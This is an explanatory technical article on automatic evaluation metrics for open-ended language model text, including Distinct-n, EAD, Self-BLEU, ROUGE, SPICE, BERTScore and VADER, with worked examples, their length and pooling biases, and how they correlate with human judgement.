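# Automatic metrics for open-ended language model text: Distinct-n, Self-BLEU, ROUGE, SPICE, BERTScore and VADER

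## What an automatic text metric compares

An automatic text metric is a procedure that takes one or more texts and returns a number. Researchers use these metrics to score what language models write because paying people to read thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. Human judgement remains the standard, and *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric's score as a proxy for the rating a person would give. Early metrics such as BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, count the words and phrases that a machine's text shares with a person's. Later ones compare numerical representations of meaning. The most recent approach uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts.

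Six metrics that take relatively little compute are common in studies of longer, open-ended text. Researchers treat Distinct-n and Self-BLEU as measures of variety, ROUGE, SPICE and BERTScore as measures of agreement with a human-written text, and VADER as a measure of positive or negative tone.

### Why open-ended text has no answer key

A program can check the answer to "What is the capital of France?" by matching strings, because there is only one right answer. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) gives "Once upon a time" as an example of a prompt with no right answer. A good story model should continue it in many ways, so overlap with one human continuation cannot cover the full range of valid outputs, as *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) notes.

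A good reply can score very low when its wording differs from the reference. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) gives examples of this in BLEU scores for generated replies. Two replies from the EMPATHIC dialogue dataset have BLEU scores of 0.07 and 0.05, but they score 0.71 and 0.64 on BLEURT, a metric trained to imitate human ratings.

Collecting more human answers helps less than one might hope. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, which had a median of 14 human replies each. It compared each model's answer with all the replies and kept the best match score. On ROUGE-L, which measures words shared in the same order, the models averaged between 17% and 22%. Answers borrowed from unrelated questions averaged about 12%, more than half of each model's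 score.

Text also has more than one property to score. Nguyen separates quality, diversity and consistency, and gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer the shop opens at weekends and then that it closes on Saturday. The two sentences contradict each other, though each is fine when read alone.

### Three sentences and the units that metrics count

Three short sentences are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

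- R, the reference: "the plan is good and the costs are low"
- A: "this proposal works well since it is cheap"
- B: "the plan is not good and the costs are low"

A paraphrases R and means nearly the same thing, though a strict reader might object that A makes low cost the reason the plan works, which R does not. B repeats R with one added word that contradicts its main claim, but still makes the same claim about the costs. A good measure of meaning should place A close to R and B clearly further away.

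A *token* is the unit a metric counts, usually a word and sometimes a piece of a word. R has nine tokens. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. R's first three bigrams, or two-token runs, are "the plan", "plan is" and "is good". A *reference* is a text, usually by a human writer, that a metric compares generated text with. R is the reference here.

*Precision* is the share of the output that also occurs in the reference. Nine of the ten tokens in B occur in R, which gives 0.9. *Recall* is the share of the reference that also occurs in the output, and since B contains every token of R, its recall is 1. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

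$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.95 for B. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an output needs both high precision and high recall to score well. The single word "plan" as a complete answer has a precision of 1 against R, but a recall of 1/9 and an F1 of 0.2. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports F1 on open-ended tasks to balance faithfulness to the reference against coverage of its content.

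A shares only the word "is" with R, so its precision is 1/8, its recall is 1/9 and its F1 is about 0.12. Plain word counting therefore scores the contradiction at 0.95 and the paraphrase at 0.12, though a reader would want the paraphrase to score higher.

The usual remedy is to compare embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word or a text, with similar lists for similar uses. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists by the angle between them. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their geometric lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cheap" is (3, 4), "inexpensive" is (4, 3) and "Tuesday" is (4, −3). Each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, for "cheap" and "inexpensive", and 0 for "cheap" and "Tuesday". This comparison can give A credit for "cheap" where R has "costs are low". It is less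 useful against B because, as Oliva and colleagues warn, embeddings may represent two sentences as similar even when a negation gives them opposite meanings.

Precision and recall also have a second sense in this literature. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) applies them to whole collections of text. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that fall in the region human texts occupy, and recall is the share of human texts that fall in the region the model's outputs occupy. These measures describe a model's quality and diversity, whereas token precision and recall compare a single output with its reference.

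### What goes into each score

Distinct-n and Self-BLEU are self-comparison metrics, which compare a model's outputs with one another, or a text with itself, without using a reference. Neither measures whether the text makes sense, and Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that a model generating random words achieves a perfect Self-BLEU score. ROUGE, SPICE and BERTScore are reference-based metrics, which compare an output with a reference, so anything narrow or odd about the reference affects the score.

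VADER belongs to neither group because it scores the sentiment of a single text. To measure "consistency" with it, a researcher has to score both the output and a human text, then calculate the difference. A review that complains of missing experiments and one that complains of bad prose can therefore be rated perfectly consistent if their sentiment scores are equal.

Nearly all of these scores appear side by side in ReviewBench, a benchmark for machine-written peer reviews introduced in *ReviewAgents* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table gives the labels that *ReviewAgents* uses for five of the metrics. The label for BERTScore comes from *Beyond Imitation* (2026), another study of machine-written reviews, because ReviewBench's "BERTScore" column reports a sentiment comparison made with the language model BERT rather than the metric described here.

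| Metric | What goes in | What it counts | Original task | Present claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | One text or a set of outputs | Different n-grams as a share of all n-grams | Conversation models (2016) | Language diversity |
| Self-BLEU | Several outputs of one model | N-grams that each output shares with the others | Benchmarking text generators (2018) | Language diversity, after inversion |
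| ROUGE | Output and reference | Shared n-grams, or the longest shared sequence | Summarization (2004) | Semantic consistency |
| SPICE | Output and reference | Shared objects, attributes and relations | Image captions (2016) | Semantic consistency |
| BERTScore | Output and reference | Tokens matched by their embeddings | Translation, captions, paraphrase (2020) | Semantic consistency |
| VADER | One text | Words that carry sentiment, adjusted by rules | Social media posts (2014) | Sentiment consistency, after comparing two results |

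The last two columns differ considerably. The same SPICE procedure now scores both captions, which name a few objects in a picture, and peer reviews, which argue for a page or more. Oliva and colleagues note more generally that researchers designed and validated most metrics for one task, on data that provide little evidence of how well the metrics work on the next.

The word "semantic" can be especially misleading. *Beyond Imitation* uses ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, as part of its evidence on semantic consistency with human reviews. One system's reviews score high on ROUGE-1, and the paper suggests that they may use the same technical vocabulary as the human reviews while stressing different strengths and weaknesses. If so, the high score has little to do with whether the reviews agree.

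### How researchers test a metric

A meta-evaluation is a test of a metric, usually by its agreement with human judgement. People rate a set of texts, the metric scores the same texts, and a correlation sums up how well the two lists match. The common choice is Spearman's ρ, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the rankings. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With no ties,

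$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of things ranked and d the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric swaps the middle two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8.

Pearson's r, the other common choice, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and it can differ from ρ on the same data. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compared BERTScore with a panel of LLM judges over 32 system configurations and found a ρ of 0.704 but an r of 0.538. BERTScore's scores ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08 out of 10, while the judges' ranged from 3.30 to 9.39.

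When metric scores are correlated with human scores, the unit of comparison matters more than the correlation formula. *Item-level correlation* compares the scores of individual texts, while *system-level correlation* compares each model's average scores. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in translation results from 2018, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 for individual segments.

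Averaging explains the gap. Suppose model X is truly better than model Y by 0.05 on some scale, and a metric's score for each text has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If we compare one output from each model, X's output gets the higher score about 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging the scores over 400 outputs from each model nearly cancels the random errors, so X gets the higher average more than 99.9% of the time, even though the individual scores are no more accurate.

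Averaging cancels only random errors, though. If the metric also gives short answers higher scores, and Y writes shorter ones, averaging makes the wrong result more certain. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) separates random error from bias by measuring how often a metric picks the wrong one of two systems. On summaries from 17 systems, ROUGE was wrong for 29.6% of pairs, and 29.4 percentage points of that would remain with unlimited text to score. BERTScore was wrong for 33.0% there but only 10.2% in translation, so a good record in one task is weak evidence about another. Krishnappa and colleagues found a length bias in BERTScore precision, which ranked their five models almost exactly from the shortest average answer to the longest. Once they removed the effect of length, the largest gap between two models shrank from 0.63 standard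 deviations to 0.09.

System-level correlations also make a metric look better than it is when the systems compared differ widely in quality. Published comparisons usually involve systems of similar quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reported that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near 0 for pairs of systems with the small score differences common in practice. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) found similarly weak correlations for newer models. It had 20 open models fill gaps in stories and compared five metrics, including ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, with an LLM judge's quality ratings. The highest system-level correlation was 0.141 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation like Spearman's ρ. This may be partly because the models' ratings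 were so close, since 19 of the 20 averaged between 3.6 and 4.0 out of 5 with a moderately detailed prompt. The LLM judge is also an imperfect substitute for human raters, as it agreed with two human annotators at a ρ of only about 0.6.

Automatic metrics usually rank models well and score single texts poorly, but not always. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, came first at the system level and eighteenth at the item level, while BERTScore came sixth at the system level and third at the item level. The organizers had no settled explanation. Anyone quoting a metric's correlation should therefore also give the level.

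A system-level correlation between a metric and human ratings has only as many data points as there are systems, often about a dozen, and most of those in *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) were not statistically significant. Human raters also disagree with each other. In Garcés Arias's study, two raters scored the same continuations for overall quality, and their scores correlated at ρ = 0.529, so some of a metric's apparent error on individual items is noise in the ratings.

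### Form diversity and content diversity

With diversity scores, the first difficulty is deciding what people should rate. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separate *form diversity*, variety in wording and sentence structure, from *content diversity*, variety in what is said. To test metrics on content alone, they had crowdworkers write sets of answers with either varied or uniform content, and encouraged varied wording in both.

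Take the question "What shall we do on Saturday?" and two invented sets of answers.

- First set: "go to the museum"; "go to the beach"; "go to the cinema"
- Second set: "take a mountain hike"; "walk up some hills"; "climb one nearby peak"

The first set contains three different outings in one sentence pattern, and the second contains one outing in three wordings. Each set has twelve tokens. The first has six different words, a share of 0.5, and the second has twelve, a share of 1. A count of different words therefore gives the higher score to the set with only one idea.

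## Distinct-n: the share of n-grams that are not repeated

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a body of text, divided by the number of n-grams in total:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

An n-gram that occurs four times adds four to the denominator and one to the numerator. The score is 1 when no n-gram is repeated, and it approaches 0 as repetition increases. The shares of different words in the two sets of Saturday plans, 0.5 and 1, are their Distinct-1 scores.

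The three sentences R, A and B have 9, 8 and 10 tokens, or 27 in total. R contains eight different words, because "the" occurs twice. A adds seven more (all its words except "is"), and B adds only "not". Distinct-1 is therefore 16/27, or 0.59. Of the 24 bigrams, 17 are different, so Distinct-2 is 17/24, or 0.71.

Distinct-n measures form diversity, so it can score a pair of paraphrases as more diverse than a pair of contradictory sentences. R and its paraphrase A together have a Distinct-1 of 15/17, or 0.88. R and B contradict each other but use nearly the same words, so their Distinct-1 is only 9/19, or 0.47.

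### Chatbots that answered "I don't know"

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced Distinct-n. Neural chatbots of the time gave the same dull replies to almost everything. When a model trained on film subtitles was asked "what is your name", its top-ranked reply was "I don't know". Four stock phrases made up 32% of the standard model's replies on the subtitle data.

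The standard model picked the likeliest reply T to a message S, and a bland reply is fairly likely after any message. Li and colleagues instead looked for the reply with the highest value of

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The second term penalizes replies that are probable whatever the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To check that the replies had become more varied, the researchers counted the different words and bigrams across all the replies and divided by the total number of words. One version of their method raised Distinct-1 on Twitter conversations from 0.023 to 0.051, and Distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. (They divided bigrams by words too, which would give the three sentences a Distinct-2 of 17/27, or 0.63. Later papers generally divide bigrams by bigrams.)

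In the same results, an older chatbot based on machine translation scored well above the new model, with a Distinct-1 of 0.098 and a Distinct-2 of 0.351. But crowdworkers who compared the two systems' replies to 1,000 messages preferred the new model. Li and colleagues had told them to favour replies that were specific to the message. Distinct-n is calculated from the replies alone, so it cannot measure this.

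### Why longer text scores lower

Li and colleagues divided by the number of words "to avoid favoring long sentences", since a longer text usually contains more different words. But the division overcorrects and favors short texts. Every new token adds one to the denominator, while the numerator grows only if the token has not occurred before, which becomes rarer as the text goes on.

An artificial source of text makes the effect exact. Suppose it draws each word at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a particular word is 1 − 1/V, so the chance that N draws all miss it is (1 − 1/V)^N. The word therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/V)^N. Adding this up over all V words gives the expected number of different words, and dividing by N gives, on average,

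$$\text{Distinct-1} = \frac{V\left(1-(1-1/V)^N\right)}{N}$$

If we draw words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, we should expect about 95 different words in 100 draws, 632 in 1,000 and 993 in 5,000. The corresponding Distinct-1 scores are 0.95, 0.63 and 0.20, even though the source is the same.

Language researchers met this problem long before chatbots. Distinct-1 within one text is the same quantity as the *type-token ratio*, and *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 1940s studies of children's speech, in which a child's score fell the more the child spoke. One common remedy, a moving window, computes the ratio over every stretch of, say, 50 consecutive tokens and averages the results, so that long and short texts are measured over the same length. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) uses this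 method to compare passages of different lengths in scientific papers.

Some comparisons remain valid despite the bias. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), texts by language models averaged 466 words, 249 of them different, and human texts averaged 273 words, 131 of them different. Dividing the averages gives 0.54 for the models and 0.48 for the people. The model texts score higher even though their length lowers the ratio, and they also have the higher moving-window score, at 43.0 against 38.5. If the shorter human texts had scored higher, the simple ratio could not have shown whether vocabulary or length was responsible.

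The amount of text also matters when researchers pool many short texts. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) tracked a logarithmic version of the type-token ratio as it added tweets to a collection. All the models tended to score higher than people when the collection was small. A study that reports only one collection size cannot show whether such a difference would persist as the collection grew.

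### Expectation-Adjusted Distinct

Liu and colleagues proposed to divide by the number of different words that an even random source would produce at the same length. If a text has N tokens, U of them different, its Expectation-Adjusted Distinct, or EAD, is

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1-(1-1/V)^N\right)}$$

This is the same as dividing a text's Distinct-1 by the Distinct-1 of random words. The artificial source above now scores about 1 at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 words, as it should.

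Liu and colleagues compared the new score, EAD, with human ratings of replies from ten dialogue systems on two datasets, DailyDialog (everyday conversations) and OpenSubtitles (film dialogue). Crowdworkers rated the diversity of the replies in groups of 15. Across the ten systems, Spearman's ρ with the ratings on DailyDialog was 0.42 for Distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On OpenSubtitles, it was 0.62 for Distinct-1 and 0.65 for EAD.

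The improvement on OpenSubtitles is limited, since the two metrics rank the ten systems identically except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The systems' replies were also similar in length, averaging between 8 and 11 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about chatbots whose answers differ by hundreds of words.

The instructions to the raters are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues asked them to judge lexical diversity, told them not to count distinct words because new words are harder to add to a longer sentence, and asked whether each sentence was diverse "at its length". So the raters were adjusting for length, as EAD does. Their agreement with EAD is evidence that it adjusts for length reasonably well, but not that people make this adjustment without being asked.

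### Two assumptions behind the correction

EAD would be independent of text length if writers drew their words evenly from the vocabulary, but in real text a few words such as "the" and "of" are very common and most are rare. Liu and colleagues knew this, and assumed that the expected count for real text would grow roughly in proportion to the count for even draws. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls EAD a "robust, length-independent measure" of lexical richness.

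This can fail for a slightly less artificial source. Suppose the source has a fixed distribution over 10,000 words, with half of its tokens drawn uniformly from 100 common words and the other half uniformly from the 9,900 rare ones.

| Tokens | Expected different words | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 587 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 4,026 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 9,937 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

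EAD falls by almost a third between 100 and 1,000 tokens, nearly as much as Distinct-1, and later rises back towards 1. In a short sample, common words have not yet repeated much. In a very long one, nearly every word in the vocabulary has appeared, and how often each occurs no longer affects EAD. EAD hardly changes between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, so a test confined to that range would not have revealed its dependence on length.

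Tests on real text gave mixed results too. Liu and colleagues found that EAD was stable across lengths on large open-domain collections such as OpenSubtitles and Reddit, but declined for longer texts on Twitter. They suspect that Twitter's limit on message length makes people pack more into fewer words. They advise plotting the score against length on the relevant data before relying on it, which takes little work.

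The second assumption is V, the vocabulary size. Liu and colleagues recommend a common value such as 30,522, the size of BERT's vocabulary, and say that the exact figure makes little difference above about 30,000. This is true for small samples but not for their DailyDialog scores, which cover about 5,800 replies of some nine words each, or roughly 54,000 tokens. At that size, the expected number of different words is about 25,300 if V is 30,522 and about 41,700 if V is 100,000. Raising V from 30,522 to 100,000 would therefore cut every EAD score by about 39%.

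The size of the correction also depends on V. When the vocabulary is much larger than the text, random draws almost never repeat a word, so the expected count is close to N and EAD is almost equal to Distinct-1. For the 27 tokens in the three sentences, setting V to 30,522 gives an expected count of 26.99 and an EAD of 0.59, the same as Distinct-1. Setting V to 16, the number of different words that occur, gives an expected count of 13.2 and an EAD of 1.21.

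So the correction has almost no effect at the length of a typical single answer. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* applies EAD to bigrams within individual passages. For a passage of 100 bigrams and a V of 30,522, the expected number of different bigrams is 99.8, so EAD nearly equals Distinct-2 and keeps almost all of whatever length bias Distinct-2 has at that size.

Papers that report EAD can calculate it quite differently, because researchers disagree on what V means for longer n-grams. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises the vocabulary size to the power n, which gives the number of possible n-grams. A vocabulary of 30,522 words allows about 932 million bigrams. Random draws would almost never repeat one, so EAD for bigrams is practically equal to Distinct-2. *Where does output diversity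 collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) keeps V at the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary for every n from 1 to 5 and averages the five results. The correction then has a real effect, but 10,000 n-grams with no repeats would score 1.05 with a V of 100,000, so the paper caps the score at 1.

### What goes into the pool

A researcher has to decide which texts to count together before computing any of these scores. If a chatbot answers "I don't know" eight times to each of 100 prompts, its output is about as repetitive as possible, but its Distinct-1 depends entirely on that decision.

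| Texts counted together | Repetition that lowers the score | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time, then averaged | Within an answer | 3/3 = 1 |
| Eight answers to one prompt | Within and between those answers | 3/24 = 0.125 |
| All answers to all prompts | Anywhere in the output | 3/2,400 = 0.00125 |

Li and colleagues had to pool replies across prompts to catch a model that gave everyone the same reply. Pooling also made their scores low. A Distinct-1 of 0.05 can be an improvement when it is computed over thousands of replies, but it would be terrible for a single paragraph. One drawback of pooling is that a test set with more varied topics will draw more varied words from any model that stays on topic.

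Recent studies of variety usually sample several answers to each prompt. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) computes Distinct-1 over a model's sampled solutions to one maths problem, with a limit of up to 8,192 tokens per solution. A training method that merely shortened the solutions would tend to raise this score. The paper also reports other measures, including an LLM judge's rating of how much the reasoning differs, and their agreement is better evidence of variety than Distinct-1 alone.

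Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, generated eight continuations of each conversation and removed exact duplicates before counting n-grams. Eight copies of "I don't know" then become one, and the Distinct-1 of 0.125 in the table becomes 1. The researchers found less variety in models trained to follow instructions than in *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. The less varied models probably also produced more exact duplicates, in which case removing them made the gap look smaller than it was. The researchers then averaged the scores over conversations, giving a conversation 0 if none of its continuations was long enough to contain an n-gram of the required length. A set of one-word replies would therefore get a Distinct-2 of 0, the lowest possible score.

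Pooling several answers also mixes two kinds of repetition. The score falls when a story repeats its own sentences and when different stories repeat one another. This may explain part of a result in Karouzos and colleagues. They sampled 16 stories per prompt and found that EAD rose from 0.23 for a base model to 0.80 after further training, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model expresses the same content in varied words. But base models often get stuck in loops at low temperatures, where sampling is less random, and the researchers used a lower temperature than the one recommended for the base model. Some of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story. Scoring each story separately would help to settle this.

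Distinct-n also depends on what we count as a word. Suppose we write the three sentences with capital letters and full stops. If we split the text at spaces, "The" and "the" are different tokens and each full stop stays attached to the word before it, so Distinct-1 is 17/27, or 0.63. If we lowercase everything and treat full stops as separate tokens, it is 17/30, or 0.57. A tokenizer that breaks rare words into pieces changes both counts, because pieces such as "ing" recur in many words.

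The simplest protection against length bias is to truncate every output to the same number of tokens before scoring. This compares only the openings, so a model that begins every answer with the same polite sentence will look more repetitive than it is. Outputs can also end early without truncation. When Wang and colleagues tuned their system more strongly towards diversity, it tended to stop too soon, and shorter outputs raise Distinct-n even when their wording is no more varied.

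### Why Distinct-4 is nearly always high

The choice of n has a large effect. For the three sentences, Distinct-1 to Distinct-4 are 0.59, 0.71, 0.76 and 0.83, even though B is just R with "not" added. That addition puts one new word in the pool but four new 4-grams, because every run of four tokens that includes "not" is new. Small changes in wording therefore reduce the measured repetition much more at n = 4 than at n = 1.

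There are also far more possible 4-grams. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a trillion. Grammar rules out most, but fluent writers still rarely repeat four words in a row unless they use a stock phrase, quote something or repeat a technical name. Each of the three sentences alone has a Distinct-4 of 1, as would most paragraphs. Long outputs, such as the peer reviews in ReviewBench, can easily be scored one text at a time, but Distinct-4 then mainly detects looping and boilerplate. Competent models all score near the maximum, so small differences in length or formatting can decide their ranking.

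Random words score higher on Distinct-n than coherent text does. If we drew 466 tokens uniformly at random from BERT's vocabulary, we would expect a Distinct-1 of 0.99, compared with about 0.54 for the model-written texts of that average length in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*. Coherent text has to repeat words, both common ones like "the" and "is" and those that name its subject. EAD does not correct for this, because it uses random words as its standard and gives them a score of about 1.

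Real systems can benefit from this weakness. Wang and colleagues built a system that switches between a base model and its instruction-trained counterpart as it writes, to combine the variety of one with the quality of the other. They compared several rules for when to switch, including switching at random. On measures of wording, including Distinct-n, random switching supplied 26.3% of the best available trade-offs between diversity and quality, not far behind the best rule's 30.7%. On measures of meaning, it supplied 17.0%, compared with 31.3% for the best rule. They also found that the instruction-trained model did well on the wording measures when sampled at high temperature, because it then produced long, low-quality text that inflated the scores.

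## Self-BLEU and its inverse: how much outputs repeat one another

Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases a model's outputs share. Unlike Distinct-n on pooled outputs, it counts only overlap between different outputs. It scores each output with the translation metric BLEU, using the model's other outputs in place of human translations. A high score means low diversity, so many papers report an inverse.

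### How BLEU works

BLEU starts from n-gram precision, which is easy to inflate by repeating words. Every token of "the the the the" occurs in R, so its precision would be 1. BLEU therefore *clips* each count, so that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. R contains "the" twice, which reduces the precision to 2/4. *BLEUBERI* (2025), a study of BLEU as a training signal for chatbots, explains that with several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

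BLEU then computes this clipped precision, pₙ, for every n from 1 to a maximum N, usually 4, and takes the geometric mean of the results. Because the geometric mean multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the score zero.

Because very short outputs can have perfect precision, BLEU adds a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output's length c and the length r of the reference closest to it in length:

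$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The output "the costs" has perfect unigram (single-token) and bigram precision against R, but c is 2 and r is 9, so the penalty multiplies its score by 0.03. Long outputs need no such penalty because extra words not in the reference already lower precision.

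### Scoring each output against the others

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU in a platform for testing text generators. Many generators of the time were generative adversarial networks, which are trained against a second network that learns to distinguish their output from human text. These generators are prone to *mode collapse*, in which they produce only a few very similar texts. BLEU against human text cannot detect this because, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out, a network that only repeats one sentence from its training corpus gets a perfect score.

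Zhu and colleagues instead scored each output against all the others and averaged the results. For K outputs y₁ to y_K,

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{BLEU}(y_i,\ \text{all outputs except } y_i)$$

Suppose one model wrote all three of our sentences. With n up to 2 and no smoothing, the scores are:

| Output | Unigram precision | Bigram precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
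| R | 9/9 | 7/8 | 1 | 0.94 |
| B | 9/10 | 7/9 | 1 | 0.84 |
| A | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0.88 | 0 |

The average is 0.59. Only "is good" lowers R's score, because B has "not" between the two words. R has nine tokens, which is equally close to A's eight and B's ten. BLEU usually uses the shorter reference in a tie, so R gets no brevity penalty. Using the longer one would lower its score to 0.84.

Sentence A scores exactly 0 even though it shares the word "is" with both other sentences. This is because it has no bigram in common with either, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero.

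Clipping can also make a set look more diverse on Self-BLEU when an output is stuck in a loop, while Distinct-n would fall. If R's sentence appeared twice in the same output, the second copy would add no matches, so its precisions would fall to 9/18 and 7/17, and its BLEU from 0.94 to 0.45.

### Different calculations under one name

Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, found no standard implementation of Self-BLEU and very different versions in use. The table below shows how much the choice of version affects the score for the three sentences. Each row after the first changes one thing about the first row's calculation.

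| Calculation | Self-BLEU | 1 − Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All other outputs as references, n up to 2, no smoothing | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| One pair of outputs at a time | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| n up to 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Add-one smoothing for bigrams | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Counts pooled over all outputs before computing precision | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Each output included among its own references | 1.00 | 0.00 |

*Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) and *SMCLM* (2025), a study of paraphrase generation, compute BLEU for every pair of outputs and average the results. In our example, four of the six ordered pairs involve A and score 0, which lowers the average. If each output is instead scored against all the others at once, R and B score highly because each has one close match, and A does not lower their scores.

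The gap can be much wider. If ten outputs form five pairs of exact duplicates and otherwise share nothing, Self-BLEU is 1 when each output is scored against all the others together, because every output has a perfect match. The pairwise version gives 0.11, because each output matches only one of the other nine. Scoring against all the others measures how much of an output occurs somewhere else in the set, while the pairwise version measures how similar two outputs are on average. If a paper reports only "Self-BLEU", readers can't tell which version it used.

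**An output among its own references.** If each output is included among its own references, it matches itself perfectly and every model scores 1. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) defines Self-BLEU as the BLEU of the generated set against that same set, which, taken literally, gives this result. Buzzard suspected that the original code may include each text among its own references. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that all models scored 1 after a change to the official code. A score of exactly 1 is easy to notice, but the mistake would be harder to spot if only some outputs were included among their own references.

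**The maximum n.** Longer n-grams are less likely to recur, so raising the maximum n usually lowers the score. It can also change how models rank. In Zhu and colleagues' results for six models trained on image captions, TextGAN was the third most diverse with n up to 2, at 0.942. With n up to 3 it was the least diverse, at 0.931, because the other five models' scores fell much further. The gap between the most and least diverse models also grew, from 0.05 with n up to 2 to 0.37 with n up to 5. *SMCLM* stops at n = 3 to accommodate short sentences, which is sensible because a three-word reply contains no 4-gram.

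**Smoothing.** Researchers often add to the counts so that having no matches at one n-gram length does not make the whole score zero. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), which compares versions of BLEU for machine-written descriptions of code, lists one that adds 1 to both the matches and the total for n of 2 and above. This changes A's bigram precision from 0/7 to 1/8 and its BLEU from 0 to 0.11. An output with seven bigrams and no match gets 1/8, while one with 99 gets 1/100, so short outputs look more repetitive than long ones even when neither has a match. A milder method in the NLTK library replaces a count of zero with 0.1, which gives A about 0.04 and the set 0.60.

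Self-BLEU depends on how the text is split into tokens. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found that common ways of computing ordinary BLEU differed by up to 1.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, mainly because researchers split and normalized the reference text differently. Tokenizers that break words into pieces can also raise Self-BLEU. If two answers mention the same unusual name and the tokenizer splits it into four pieces, the answers share a 4-gram from that one word alone.

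These differences matter less when a study scores all its systems in the same way. Buzzard tested a technique that makes a paraphrasing model commit to particular words earlier in the writing process. On a scale of 0 to 100, BLEU against human paraphrases rose from 30.8 to 34.2, but Self-BLEU over five paraphrases of each question rose from 59.5 to 81.8. Quality improved, but variety fell sharply, which the usual scores would not have shown.

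### Why more outputs raise the score

Adding a reference can never lower a clipped precision. The limit on each n-gram is its highest count in any reference, and one more reference can only leave that limit where it is or raise it. B scores 0 with A as its only reference and 0.84 once R joins. (The brevity penalty can pull slightly the other way if the new reference is longer than the output and closest to it in length.)

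A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that each n-gram of an output has a 2% chance of occurring in any one other output, independently of the rest. With m other outputs as references, the chance that it occurs in at least one is

$$1-(1-0.02)^m$$

This is 8% for 4 references, 17% for 9, 86% for 99 and practically 100% for 999, even though the writer is the same. The rise is more gradual for real text because real n-grams differ greatly in how common they are. The pairwise version avoids this problem because the expected similarity of two outputs does not depend on how many others there are.

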